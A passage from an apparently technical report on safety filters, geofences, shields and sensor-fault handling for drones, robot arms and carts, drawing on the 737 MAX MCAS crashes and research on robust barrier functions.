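where h measures the room left after the backup manoeuvre, v is the speed towards the border, and β sets how late the filter acts. Dividing by v makes the filter brake early at high speed without making it overcautious when the drone drifts slowly near the edge. The backup command also pushes the drone slightly inwards, because a drone that stopped exactly on the border would leave the pilot with no control.

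In a second test, the pilot sent no commands from a height of 70 m, to imitate a lost radio link. The drone fell at up to 60 km/h, and the filter stopped its fall 1.8 m above the ground. The program runs on a 10-gram microcontroller. A drawback of blending is that the drone moves slowly along the border as well as towards it. The method also depends on strong motors. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) reports simulations in which a drone with too little acceleration could not satisfy the barrier conditions around obstacles.

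NASA's Safeguard takes a cruder approach so that it can stay independent of the autopilot. Dill and colleagues observe that most commercial geofences share the autopilot's sensors, processor and operating system, so if the autopilot fails, the geofence fails too, a hazard known as a "fly-away". In 2010 an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an unmanned naval helicopter, stopped responding to commands and entered protected airspace around Washington. *Defining a Good Geofence for UAS*, by Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues, describes another case, in which a drone flew away from Fort Huachuca in Arizona.

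Safeguard is a separate box with its own satellite receiver, motion sensors and altimeter. The operator loads one keep-in zone and any number of keep-out zones before the flight. For each zone, the device maintains three borders:

| Border | Position | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | The drawn border | The drone must never cross it |
| Terminate | ε inside the hard border | Safeguard signals for the flight to end |
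| Warning | Further in, at ε times a factor above 1 | The pilot or autopilot gets a chance to turn away |

The distance ε is the furthest the drone could travel if its motors lost power at that moment. At 15 m/s and a height of 30 m, a drone without power falls for 2.5 s and travels 37 m horizontally, ignoring air resistance. From 100 m, it travels 68 m. Both distances are longer than the 20 m the ordinary drone needs to brake, but it can brake only if its autopilot is working.

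A crash may be acceptable over an empty field, but the operator might combine the power cut with a parachute when the drone is over people. In many of the flight tests, the terminate signal triggered a landing instead of a power cut, to spare the drones. Afman and colleagues propose a device that cuts off part of each propeller, so the drone keeps a little lift but has to come down.

### Zones for one joint or one tool

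A robot arm also needs zones for its parts. Suppose the arm's base joint must not turn past 90° because a walkway lies beyond. The joint turns at 90° per second, the controller reacts after 0.1 s, and the joint then slows steadily to a stop in 0.3 s. It turns 9° before the brakes act and 13.5° while braking, so the controller has to trigger the stop at 67.5°.

A joint limit is easy to check but coarse, because it keeps the arm out of the whole sector even when the arm is folded and couldn't reach the walkway. A tool zone is more precise. The controller uses all the joint angles and link lengths to compute the gripper's position and compares it with the border. It typically encloses the gripper and each link in a simple shape, such as a sphere or a capsule, and checks each shape separately. In a common safety-rated design, two independent channels do the calculation, and the robot stops if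 either finds a violation or if they disagree.

An arm's position error is a fraction of a millimetre, so nearly all of its buffer is for delay and braking. However, the calculation relies on tool dimensions that somebody typed in. If a technician fits a gripper 15 cm longer and doesn't update the dimensions, the gripper can reach 15 cm into the forbidden zone without triggering a stop.

### DJI's move from barriers to warnings

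The best-known geofence, introduced in 2013 by the Chinese drone maker DJI, is no longer a hard limit. According to Fortune (2015), the system compared the drone's satellite position with a map of no-fly zones and by default stopped the drone from entering them or taking off there, though users with verified accounts could unlock some zones themselves.

On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced its own zone data for the United States with data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and turned the former no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones" (DJI, 2025). The app now alerts the pilot but doesn't stop the drone from entering. DJI began the same change in Britain and parts of the European Union a year earlier.

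DJI gave several reasons for removing its no-fly zones. Regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and none had required geofencing in over a decade. They preferred measures such as Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast an identifier, like a number plate. The old system also delayed legitimate flights, including those of emergency services, because a pilot with instant official approval still had to wait for DJI to review a separate request. In an interview covered by PetaPixel's *DJI Says Getting Rid of No-Fly Zones Will Aid Emergency Services* (2025), DJI compared the drone to a Cessna, which doesn't restrict where its pilot flies. Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, said the system was "never going to stop a bad actor" (DroneXL, 2025).

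Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, replied that there was substantial evidence that automatic geofencing had "contributed significantly to aviation safety". Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) adds that pilots can switch Remote ID off on drones under 250 grams. Days before DJI stopped enforcing geofences in the US, one of its drones of that size had damaged an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. DJI told critics that the system had always been an educational tool and that there was no evidence of increased risk in Europe.

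Neither side backed its claim about safety with figures in these exchanges. The wildfire collision doesn't show which side is right, because it happened while the old system was still in force. Schulman's case is strongest for careless pilots, because a default barrier stops them. Welsh is right that a determined intruder could get round it, but that is a weak reason to remove it for everyone else. The delays to emergency flights are a better reason, although faster unlocking would also have reduced them. The argument that the pilot is responsible doesn't apply to an AI planner, because it assumes that a person reads the alert and turns back.

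### Zones that open and close

Some rules permit or forbid entry to the same place depending on what has already happened. Suppose trucks park against an opening in a loading bay. When a truck drives away, it leaves a drop, and a cart may enter the bay only after the gate has closed.

Temporal logic is a notation for rules of this kind. The rule for the bay is

□(truck leaves → (¬cart enters W gate closes))

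where □ means "at every moment", ¬ means "not", and W means "until". If the gate never closes, the cart must never enter. Software can translate the formula into an automaton, which is a short list of states and the events that lead from one to another:

| State | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A truck leaves | Waiting |
| Waiting | The gate closes | Clear |
| Waiting | The cart enters | Violated |

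A shield is a filter that tracks this state and blocks any command that could lead to "Violated". It has to look ahead, because the cart can't stop at once. The designer divides the cart's position and speed into coarse steps and pairs each combination of the two with each state of the automaton. Software marks every pairing that includes "Violated". It then marks every pairing from which outside events could force the cart into a marked one, whatever the cart did, and repeats this until it finds no more. The unmarked pairings are the safe set. For example, if the state is "Waiting" and the cart is travelling at 2 m/s, the software marks every position within 1.4 m of the bay, because the cart needs that distance to stop, including the delay.

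This procedure also shows that the rule is incomplete. If a truck could leave at any moment, the shield would never let the cart enter, because the truck might leave just as the cart rolls in. The designer has to assume that no truck leaves while the cart is close, and something physical, such as a lock that holds the truck at the dock, has to enforce that assumption.

The number of combinations grows quickly. With 100 positions and 20 speeds, one three-state rule gives 6,000 combinations, and five give 486,000. Like a barrier condition, a shield enforces safety but not liveness, so it can't make the cart eventually deliver the crate.

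### Routes that are safe at every step

A planner can also choose a route that never risks a collision but leads through a restricted region or skips a required stop. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether a monitor could catch such commands before the vehicle carried them out. They injected faulty commands into a driving simulator. Their monitor predicted several steps ahead, and checked both driving safety and the mission: the checkpoints still to visit, the restricted regions and the remaining fuel budget. If any predicted step failed, a fallback controller slowed the car and kept it in its lane. Each method faced 108 simulated missions:

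| Monitor | Mission success rate | Restricted-zone violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Mission rules, present state only | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Mission rules and driving safety, predicted | 0.73 | 0.15 |

The monitors that checked only driving safety detected none of the faulty missions, because their constraints did not include the restricted regions. A Simplex monitor whose constraints included those regions could have enforced their borders like any others. A mission check can also enforce rules that depend on what the cart has already done, such as "visit the checkpoint first", and it can catch a bad route earlier. A border filter would let the cart drive to the entrance of a forbidden corridor and leave it stopped there, whereas a mission check can reject the route before the cart sets off, while there is still time to plan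 another.

A violation rate of 0.15 is far too high for a hard limit. Looking further ahead made more missions succeed but did not change that rate. In all 30 failed missions, the fallback controller had taken over but could not save the mission, often because traffic was dense. When Tsai and Hariri used a learned driving policy as the source of commands, success rose from 0.28 to 0.75, but zone violations were only slightly rarer than with the driving-safety monitor (0.17 against 0.22). That difference is well within the margin of error for 36 missions. A mission check like this one should therefore supplement an enforced border, not replace it.

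### When the map is wrong

All of these mechanisms assume that the recorded border is correct. If builders cut the loading dock back by 0.6 m and nobody updates the cart's map, the cart will stop exactly at the recorded border, with its front wheels over the drop. The log will show no violation, because the filter correctly enforced the border it was given. An independent device such as Safeguard would make the same mistake if it loaded the same file.

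Errors in zone boundaries are common, and they can block permitted flights or allow prohibited ones. DJI admitted that its old airport zones followed a generic international layout that did not always match the FAA's data. Vagal and colleagues took their zones from OpenStreetMap, which volunteers maintain and which lacks altitude information. Correct coordinates can also put a zone in the wrong place if they are read in the wrong coordinate system. In Britain, reading a latitude and longitude from the older national system as satellite coordinates shifts a zone by roughly 100 m, three times the buffer for an ordinary drone.

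For Safeguard, NASA borrowed the rules that airlines' navigation databases follow. The rules cover seven qualities of the data, including accuracy, completeness, timeliness and a record of every change back to the originator. They work well for catching corrupted or expired files, but are less useful for catching a zone that nobody thought to add to the map. Someone can find a missing zone only by comparing the map with the site, for instance by walking the border after every construction job.

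The cart could also carry a sensor that detects the edge directly, without a map. But if the sensor's range is only 0.5 m, the cart has to stay below 1.07 m/s, about half its top speed, wherever the map might be wrong.

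## What if a sensor reports the wrong value?

An enforcer protects the machine only if its sensor readings are accurate. Suppose the cart is 0.5 m from the line and moving at 1 m/s, but its laser scanner reads 3.0 m. The filter computes 2.75 m of leftover room instead of 0.25 m, so it passes the planner's request to accelerate. About 0.4 s later the cart crosses the line at 1.4 m/s, and the log records no violation.

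Late or missing data at least show up against a clock. Misreported data arrive on time and in the right format, and they can be wrong in several ways:

| Fault | Example on the cart | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | A bent bracket adds 0.3 m to every reading | A second sensor |
| Drift | Wheel slip adds a little more error with every metre | A landmark at a known position |
| Frozen value | The scanner repeats 0.5 m while the cart moves | The wheel counters |
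| Noise | Readings scatter by 0.1 m around the true distance | The scatter itself |
| Perception error | Software classifies the drop beyond the edge as dark floor | A different kind of sensor |
| Spoofing | An attacker sends false readings over the network | Perhaps nothing, if the attacker knows the checks |

The direction of the error matters as much as its size, because a distance reading that is too long can send the cart over the edge, while one that is too short stops it needlessly.

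*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) reports drift of up to 18% in a four-legged robot, which consistently underestimated how far it had walked. After travelling 10 m, a cart with the same fault would have up to 1.8 m less room than its software computed.

Software can reduce noise by averaging several readings, but the average of the cart's last five readings describes where the cart was 0.4 s ago. At 1 m/s, that overstates the remaining distance by 0.4 m unless the software also corrects for the cart's motion.

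An attacker can sometimes falsify a sensor's readings without access to the machine's computer. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which sound waves altered a motion sensor's readings. It also mentions the hijacking of an RQ-170 drone, where a falsified satellite signal was the suspected cause.

### Checking a reading against physics

The simplest check is whether the machine could have moved the way the readings suggest. If the scanner reads 0.5 m in one control cycle and 3.0 m in the next, 0.2 s later, both readings can be right only if the cart travelled at 12.5 m/s. Its top speed is 2 m/s, so at least one reading is wrong.

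A frozen value takes longer to find. Suppose the scanner may be off by 0.1 m and the wheel counters by 0.1 m/s. The cart is moving at 1 m/s when the scanner freezes at 0.5 m. One cycle later the distance should have fallen by about 0.2 m, but an error of 0.1 m in each of the two readings could account for that, so the check passes. After two cycles the missing 0.4 m is too large to be measurement error. By then the cart is 0.1 m from the line and needs 0.25 m to stop, so it goes over the edge even though the check has found the fault. An engineer therefore has to count the time a check takes as part of the delay and reserve room for it.

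Such a check can miss slow drift. If the scanner's error grows by 0.01 m per cycle, the readings differ from the wheel counters by only 0.05 m/s, which is within tolerance. After ten seconds the scanner overstates the distance by 0.5 m.

A skilled attacker can keep false readings within the tolerance, or replay readings recorded during an earlier, normal trip. Tan, Sundar and colleagues point out that statistical monitoring of a single sensor fails against a replay, because the recorded readings have normal statistics. A better test is whether all the sensors agree with one another and with the commands the machine has just carried out. The enforcer should also take its readings directly from the sensors, since a planner could misreport them.

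### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after an automatic function acted on false readings from a single sensor. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 157.

The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The FAA (2020) explains that the MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted further forward. At a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, they make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. MCAS corrects this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, which pushes the nose down. Like a safety envelope, it moves the controls without a command from the pilot, though it was not built as one.

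Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one. On the Lion Air aircraft, that sensor was a replacement miscalibrated during an earlier repair. The NTSB, the U.S. accident investigator, found that the vane on the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft's sensor had broken off, most likely because a bird struck it.

In both cases MCAS pushed the nose down because a sensor falsely reported a high angle of attack. The pilots could counter this with an electric trim switch, but MCAS reset when they released the switch and pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser further, regardless of its current position. These movements added up until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

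The aircraft's check on its sensor data covered only the electrical circuit. It would have marked a reading as invalid if a wire had broken, but it still labelled readings from a bent vane or a miscalibrated sensor as valid. The FAA calls such readings "valid erroneous" data. The cockpit software could also display an alert when the two sensors disagreed, but the alert worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional gauge.

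According to AVweb's *Boeing Confirms 737 MAX Software Changes, Defends Design*, Boeing defended the use of one sensor as acceptable as long as a trained pilot could recover quickly with established procedures. There was some evidence that pilots could, since the crew of the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had met the same fault, switched off the stabiliser motor and landed at their destination. After the first crash, the FAA concluded that an average crew could deal with the failure, and it ordered a revised procedure. The second crash came four months later. The FAA then required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure.

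The sensor was one of several factors. Bellamy (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed 89 findings and no single cause, and that the findings included gaps in pilot training and in the oversight of the design. According to the findings reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the crew of the previous flight had also left important details out of the aircraft's log. The Ethiopian report instead gives one probable cause, repeated nose-down commands from MCAS due to erroneous sensor input, as quoted in Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*. The NTSB objected that the crew's handling of the event should also be listed as a cause. In both reports, false sensor data drove MCAS.

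The redesign changed what MCAS does with its input and also how much harm it can do:

| | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One sensor | Both sensors; MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5° for a set time |
| Repetition | Again five seconds after the pilot releases the trim switch | Once per high-angle event |
| Total movement | No limit across repeated commands | Stops while the pilots can still control the nose with the column alone |
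| Disagreement alert | Only with the optional gauge | Always on |

Boeing chose 5.5° to exceed the normal differences between two sensors on opposite sides of the fuselage but still catch a dangerous fault. When the sensors agree to within 5.5°, the software takes the median of the two current readings and its previous output. If the previous output was 3° and one sensor reads a steady 3° while a fault makes the other swing between 1° and 5°, the output stays at 3°. If both sensors rise to 10°, the output rises to 10°.

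Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which sensor is right. MCAS can respond by switching off, because the aircraft remains flyable without it. The cart's enforcer can't do the same, because the planner would then be free to cross the line. The enforcer has to stop the cart or act on the shorter reading.

The limits on repetition and total movement may be the more useful lesson for other machines, because they work even when nobody detects the fault. MCAS still relies on them when the electrical check finds that one sensor has failed, because it then continues using only the other. The FAA considers a second, independent failure in the same flight extremely improbable, and if one occurred, the limit of a single command would cap the effect.

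### Voting, and when the majority is wrong

With three sensors, the enforcer can resolve a disagreement as well as detect it. In two-out-of-three voting, it acts on whatever at least two sensors support. For a measured quantity such as distance, taking the median has the same effect. If the true distance is 0.5 m and the cart's sensors read 0.5, 0.5 and 3.0 m, the median is correct. The average would be 1.33 m, at which the filter would allow even 2 m/s.

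The median works because a single false reading can't move it outside the range of the two correct ones. If two sensors fail in the same way, the readings might be 3.0, 3.0 and 0.5 m. The median is then 3.0 m, even though the correct reading is 0.5 m.

How often a majority of the three sensors is wrong depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a shift. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 × (1/1,000)², or 3 in a million. But if 5% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that hits all three at once, the chance of such a shared failure is 0.05 × 1/1,000, or 50 in a million. The shared causes make a wrong majority about 18 times as likely, and adding a fourth and fifth sensor of the same type would hardly help.

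Several sensors can fail for the same reason, which engineers call common-cause failure. Three identical laser scanners on the cart could share a power supply or a software bug, dust could cover all their lenses, and a wet black floor could reflect too little light for any of them. Three neural networks trained on the same images may all miss the same unusual object. The remedy is to use sensors that work on different principles, such as a laser scanner, an ultrasonic sensor and a magnetic sensor that detects a strip in the floor before the edge. Their readings are harder to compare, because each sensor has its own errors and delays, but dust on a scanner's lens doesn't affect the magnetic sensor.

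The cart could also skip the vote and always use the shortest reading. It would stop in time as long as at least one of the three sensors was right. But any one of them could halt it by reading too short, so three sensors would cause about three times as many needless stops as one. The extra stops are often worth accepting for a machine that can stop safely. This method would not have suited the 737, where pushing the nose down too much or too little can be dangerous.

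### Choosing a command for every possible state

Even healthy sensors have some error, so the enforcer never knows the exact state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, start from the set of all states that are consistent with a reading y. Call it X(y). The filter may pass a command u only if the barrier condition holds for every one of them:

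ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γh(x) for all x in X(y)

As before, h is the room left over after full braking and γ is the decay rate. Suppose the cart's sensors read 0.5 m and 1 m/s, with errors of up to 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s. The worst state consistent with these readings is 0.4 m and 1.1 m/s:

| | Readings taken as exact | Worst consistent state |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the line | 0.5 m | 0.4 m |
| Speed | 1.0 m/s | 1.1 m/s |
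| Leftover room, d − v²/4 | 0.25 m | 0.10 m |
| Highest permitted acceleration at γ = 4 per second | 0 | −1.3 m/s² |

The filter that would have let the cart hold its speed now makes it brake at 1.3 m/s².

It is easy to find the worst state for the cart, because less distance and more speed are always worse. On a complicated machine, searching the whole set in every cycle may be too slow. Dean and colleagues therefore check the condition only at the estimated state x̂ and subtract a penalty for the error:

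ḣ(x̂, u) − ε(A + B|u|) ≥ −γh(x̂)

Here ε is the largest possible error, and A and B are upper limits on how fast the terms of the condition change as the state changes. The penalty grows with the size of the command because a large command based on a wrong state can do more damage. If some command always satisfies this inequality, h is called a measurement-robust control barrier function.

The shortcut can overestimate the braking needed because it assumes the fastest possible change everywhere. For the cart at γ = 4 per second, with speeds up to 2 m/s, A is about 6.7, B is 0.5 and ε is 0.14. With these values, the inequality requires braking at 2.2 m/s², but the cart can brake at no more than 2 m/s². Checking the worst state directly showed that 1.3 m/s² is enough.

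### Experiments with wrong positions

In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on a Segway, a two-wheeled machine that has to keep its balance while it stops. It drove at 1 m/s towards a line 2 m from its starting area and used an onboard camera to estimate its position. The team compared the camera with a motion-capture system and set the upper limit of the position error at 0.4 m.

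With an ordinary barrier filter, the camera's estimate stayed on the safe side of the line, but the real Segway crossed it after 6.7 s. With the measurement-robust filter, both stayed on the safe side. A simulation with a constant error of 0.4 m gave the same result. The experiment shows the mechanism clearly, but the team tested only one simple scenario and had measured the error on the same equipment beforehand.

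Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, criticise the method on two grounds. A measurement-robust barrier function may not exist even where an ordinary one does, as the cart's brakes illustrate. The theory also gives no safety guarantee if the real error exceeds the assumed bound.

Their alternative demands extra safety wherever the command has a strong effect on h. If s is the strength of that effect, the condition becomes

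ḣ ≥ −γh + k₁s + k₂s²

with weights k₁ and k₂ that the engineer chooses. For the cart, s is v/2. With both weights set to 1 and γ = 4 per second, the cart at 0.5 m and 1 m/s has to brake at 1.5 m/s².

Engineers can build this filter without a bound on the sensor errors, but they need one to tell whether the machine will stay inside its original safe set. It will if the errors are small. If they are somewhat larger, it can stray, but only into a slightly bigger set. The proof that such a filter exists whenever an ordinary one does assumes unlimited actuators, which no machine has. Nanayakkara and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. In a corridor, large weights kept a robot safe, but when the errors were small they also kept it near the middle, so it hardly followed its intended path.

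Rober and colleagues explain why neither approach suits obstacle avoidance very well. Suppose a robot is heading for a pillar and its own position is uncertain by more than the pillar's width. The robot should pass the pillar on whichever side it is already on, but no single steering command is good for both sides, so a filter that requires one will slow the robot down or leave it stuck. A filter that uses only the estimated position will steer the robot to one side, but it may be the wrong side.

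Their compromise applies the worst case only to the part of the condition that the command can't change, and uses the estimate for the rest. A second version trains a neural network to supply the safety allowance. They simulated 1,000 flights per filter, in which a drone had to pass an obstacle 0.5 m across. At the higher of the two error levels they report, the results were:

| Filter | Unsafe flights | Flights that ran out of time | Computing time per step |
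|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Robust barrier, both weights 1 | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
| Robust barrier, weights adapted in flight | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| One command safe for every possible state | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Compromise | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Compromise, learned allowance | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

They also sent the four-legged robot past two obstacles, adding a sideways error of 0.15 m to its natural drift. With an ordinary barrier filter it avoided both obstacles in seven of ten trials, and with the learned allowance in all ten. This is a small sample. If the two filters were equally good, three collisions in twenty trials would all happen with the ordinary filter about one time in ten. The simulations are stronger evidence, but in both the simulations and the robot trials, the filter knew how large the errors could be. Rober and colleagues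 acknowledge that the learned allowance has no guarantee away from its training data. The version without learning has a quick test that can confirm a command is safe for every possible state, although not every command passes it.

### Recovering the truth from spoofed sensors

An error bound doesn't help if an attacker can make a sensor report any value, but it may still be possible to limit how many sensors the attacker controls. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) gives the condition under which the true state can then be recovered, for machines with linear equations of motion and noise-free sensors.

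Suppose the cart has three distance sensors, and at most one is wrong. The cart's true state, meaning its distance and speed, must agree with at least two of them. If another state also agreed with two, both states would agree with at least one of the same sensors, because any two pairs drawn from three sensors overlap. But one sensor's readings over several cycles, together with the known motor commands, are enough to determine the cart's distance and speed, so the two states must be the same. The software can therefore find the true state without knowing which sensor is wrong.

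If up to s sensors may report wrong values, the machine's state can be recovered with certainty only if the remaining sensors would still determine it after any 2s were removed. This requires more than 2s sensors, so at least three are needed to tolerate one faulty sensor and at least five to tolerate two.

A machine needs enough sensors, and they have to measure the right things. Suppose a cart has two distance sensors and one speed sensor, and the distance readings differ by a constant 2.5 m. The changes in both distances match the measured speed, so the readings don't show which distance is right.

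When the condition fails, several states may remain plausible. The secure safety filter of Tan, Sundar and colleagues then protects the machine in all of them:

1. Consider every way of leaving out s sensors.
2. For the remaining sensors, find the state that best explains their recent readings and the commands sent.
3. Discard that group of sensors if even the best state disagrees with the readings by more than normal noise.
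4. Project each surviving state forward to the present.
5. Choose the command nearest to the planner's that is safe for all the surviving states, with an allowance for noise.

If the cart has only two distance sensors, reading 0.5 m and 3.0 m, and both readings are consistent with its motion, the filter treats both as possible. A command that is safe at 0.5 m is also safe at 3.0 m, so the cart behaves as if the shorter reading were true. A drone is harder to protect because one reading may put it near the left border and another near the right, so that moving away from one border means moving towards the other. When the filter finds no acceptable command, it commands the drone to hover.

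Tan, Sundar and colleagues flew a drone around a square path whose corners were 0.2 m inside a boundary at ±3 m. Their software then falsified one of the position readings in four ways:

| Attack on the position reading | Ordinary safety filter | Secure safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2.5 m | Left the safe region | Returned and stayed inside |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.75 m | Stayed inside | Stayed inside |
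| Multiplied by 0.25 | Left the safe region | Returned and stayed inside |
| Shifted by 1.5 m | Left the safe region | Returned and stayed inside, but kept further from one border |

The flights show that the algorithm runs on a real drone and works against crude attacks. However, the second set of readings was an exact copy of the first, so the two sets matched until the attack began. Readings from independent sensors would always differ a little, which makes a subtle attack harder to detect. The attack also altered the readings only on their way to the computer that ran the filter. The autopilot kept its own correct estimate, so the drone could still hover when told to.

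A bigger concern is the assumption that only one sensor gives false readings. The drone carried two satellite receivers, but a false signal strong enough to fool one would probably fool the other. In such a common-cause failure, the filter could discard the correct value in step 3. A camera or an independent motion sensor would be a better second source than another receiver. The safety proof also assumes that an acceptable command always exists, which Tan, Sundar and colleagues say is hard to verify in general.

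### Where the error bound comes from

All of these filters need an upper bound on a healthy sensor's error. Engineers can derive this bound for a wheel counter or a laser scanner largely from how the device works. Nobody can do that for a neural network that estimates distance from camera images, so engineers estimate the bound from test data.

Suppose a team compares the network's estimates with the true distance in 1,000 independent images, and the error never exceeds 0.1 m. This shows, with 95% confidence, only that the error exceeds 0.1 m in fewer than about 3 in 1,000 images. The cart processes five images a second, so an error that large could still occur every 67 seconds. To show that such errors happen less than once in an eight-hour shift, the team would need about 430,000 independent images without one. Neighbouring video frames don't count as independent because they are nearly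 identical.

Even that figure holds only for conditions like those in the test. If the team collected its images in dry weather with the dock lights on, they are weak evidence of the error on a foggy evening with low sun on a wet floor. Dean and colleagues use the barrier condition to work out how much error the filter can tolerate and where to collect more data, so that the effort goes to the states where accuracy matters most. Their method can't supply data for situations nobody anticipated. A detector for unfamiliar images could slow the cart in some of those situations, if it recognises the images as unfamiliar.

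An error bound also doesn't help when the network misses an object altogether. If the software fails to detect a person in front of the cart, the filter has no distance to add 0.1 m to. The only protection is another sensor that doesn't depend on recognising the person. A laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest surface doesn't distinguish a person from a cardboard box, but the cart can stop for both.

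## What if data stop arriving, or no safe action is left?

Late or missing data can be as dangerous as false data. Suppose the cart's scanner correctly measures 0.5 m to the line, but a busy network delays the reading by 0.3 s. At 1 m/s, the cart is only 0.2 m from the line when the enforcer receives the reading, and the cart needs 0.25 m to stop. The reading is stale, meaning too old to describe the present state.

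### Time stamps and watchdog timers

The scanner time-stamps each reading so that the enforcer can detect stale data. The enforcer subtracts the stamp from the current time to get the reading's age. It can allow for a small age by assuming that the cart has moved closer since the reading, and it rejects anything older. The two clocks have to agree, because if the scanner's clock is 0.1 s ahead of the enforcer's, every reading looks 0.1 s newer than it is.

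If data stop arriving, there are no new time stamps to check, so engineers use a watchdog timer, which counts down from a set time and restarts whenever a valid reading comes in. If it reaches zero, it applies the brakes. The enforcer's computer needs a watchdog too, in separate hardware, because a crashed program can't report its own crash. The safety check itself should send the signal that restarts this second timer. If a background routine sends it, the signal may continue after the safety check has frozen.

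The cart's scanner delivers a reading every 0.2 s. A time-out of 0.2 s would stop the cart whenever a message was slightly late, while 0.5 s allows for one lost reading. But at 2 m/s the cart covers 1.0 m in 0.5 s, equal to its braking distance, so the engineer has to add the time-out to the other delays when calculating the margin.

### Treating silence as danger

A watchdog follows an older rule that a missing signal counts as a dangerous one. The oldest form of this rule is the de-energise-to-trip circuit, in which a current keeps the machine running and any interruption shuts it down. Railways have used such circuits since the 1870s. A current through the rails holds the signal at "clear" until a train's wheels short-circuit it. A broken rail or a flat battery also interrupts the current and sets the signal to "danger".

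The cart's brake can work the same way, with a spring that applies it and a current that holds it off. A cut cable then stops the cart without any software, but so does a loose connector. Where a false trip is dangerous, as with a system that floods a room with suffocating gas to put out a fire, engineers may instead use a current to trigger the system and monitor the wiring for breaks. The EU's Machinery Regulation leaves the choice of circuit open, but requires that losing or regaining power or a network connection not create a hazard.

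### How the possibilities grow

While the cart cannot detect people, the enforcer must allow for everywhere a person could have gone. Someone who walks at up to 1.6 m/s could be anywhere within 0.8 m of their last known position after half a second, and within 3.2 m after two seconds. That area grows with the square of the time, from 2 m² to 32 m².

In the worst case the person walks straight towards the cart. If the cart keeps moving at 1 m/s, the gap closes by 2.6 m every second, so half a second without data uses up 1.3 m of separation. The cart then needs another 0.5 s to brake, during which the person keeps walking:

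| Time without data before braking | Cart's movement | Person's movement | Separation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.25 m | 0.80 m | 1.05 m |
| 0.2 s | 0.45 m | 1.12 m | 1.57 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.75 m | 1.60 m | 2.35 m |
| 1.0 s | 1.25 m | 2.40 m | 3.65 m |

With these distances, the cart stops before it and the person meet. The person could still walk into the stationary cart, and whoever assesses the risk would have to accept that as harmless.

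### Staying where the machine could survive blind

Laine, Chiu and Tomlin (2020), in *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels*, generalise this calculation. Ordinary methods of avoiding obstacles assume that the machine will keep seeing the obstacle and can react to it. An eyes-closed safety kernel contains only those states from which the machine could avoid the obstacle for a set time if it saw nothing more from now on. The margin it can guarantee is

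V = max over the machine's plans of (min over the obstacle's movements and over time of d)

where d is the separation beyond the minimum allowed. The order matters: the machine commits to a plan, and the obstacle then does the worst it can against that plan. The kernel is the set of states where V is zero or more.

Software can compute it before operation in two steps, as long as the machine and the obstacle move independently:

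1. Find every state that the obstacle could reach by each later moment.
2. Find the states from which the machine can stay clear of that growing region throughout.

Inside the kernel, the planner operates freely. If the data stop or the machine comes close to the kernel's edge, a precomputed escape manoeuvre takes over until the obstacle is visible again. In an example by Laine and colleagues with a car and a slower moving obstacle, the car could escape from almost anywhere, except where the two were already touching or the car was heading for the obstacle and too close to turn away. Looking up the right command takes milliseconds, but computing the kernel has the same exponential growth as other grid methods.

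The guarantee lasts only for the chosen time, unless the kernel stops shrinking as that time gets longer, as it nearly did within 5 s in the example. The guarantee also assumes that the machine detects the loss of data immediately. For the cart at 1 m/s, a kernel computed for instant detection would require 1.05 m of separation, but with a 0.5 s time-out the cart needs 2.35 m (first and third rows of the table).

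### Hidden areas

A machine cannot sense what is behind a shelf or beyond its sensors' range. Laine and colleagues assume that an obstacle may be anywhere outside that range. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) divides the surroundings into free, occupied and unknown space, and lets the planner use only space that the sensors have shown to be free. The free space grows as the robot moves.

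Their robot used a neural network to draw boxes around furniture, so they also had to allow for the network's mistakes. In each of about 400 sample rooms, they measured how much the boxes had to be enlarged to enclose every object from every viewpoint, then chose an enlargement that was enough for nearly all the rooms. In simulations of 100 new rooms, the rate of missed obstacles stayed below the chosen limit. Another method, which averaged the errors over viewpoints, exceeded its limit at every setting because the viewpoints a robot gets depend on its route. In these experiments and in trials with a four-legged robot, safety improved by up to 40% over the alternatives.

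The furniture stood still, though. When people are around, floor that was empty two seconds ago may be occupied now, so the software has to mark free space as unknown again, working inwards from the edges.

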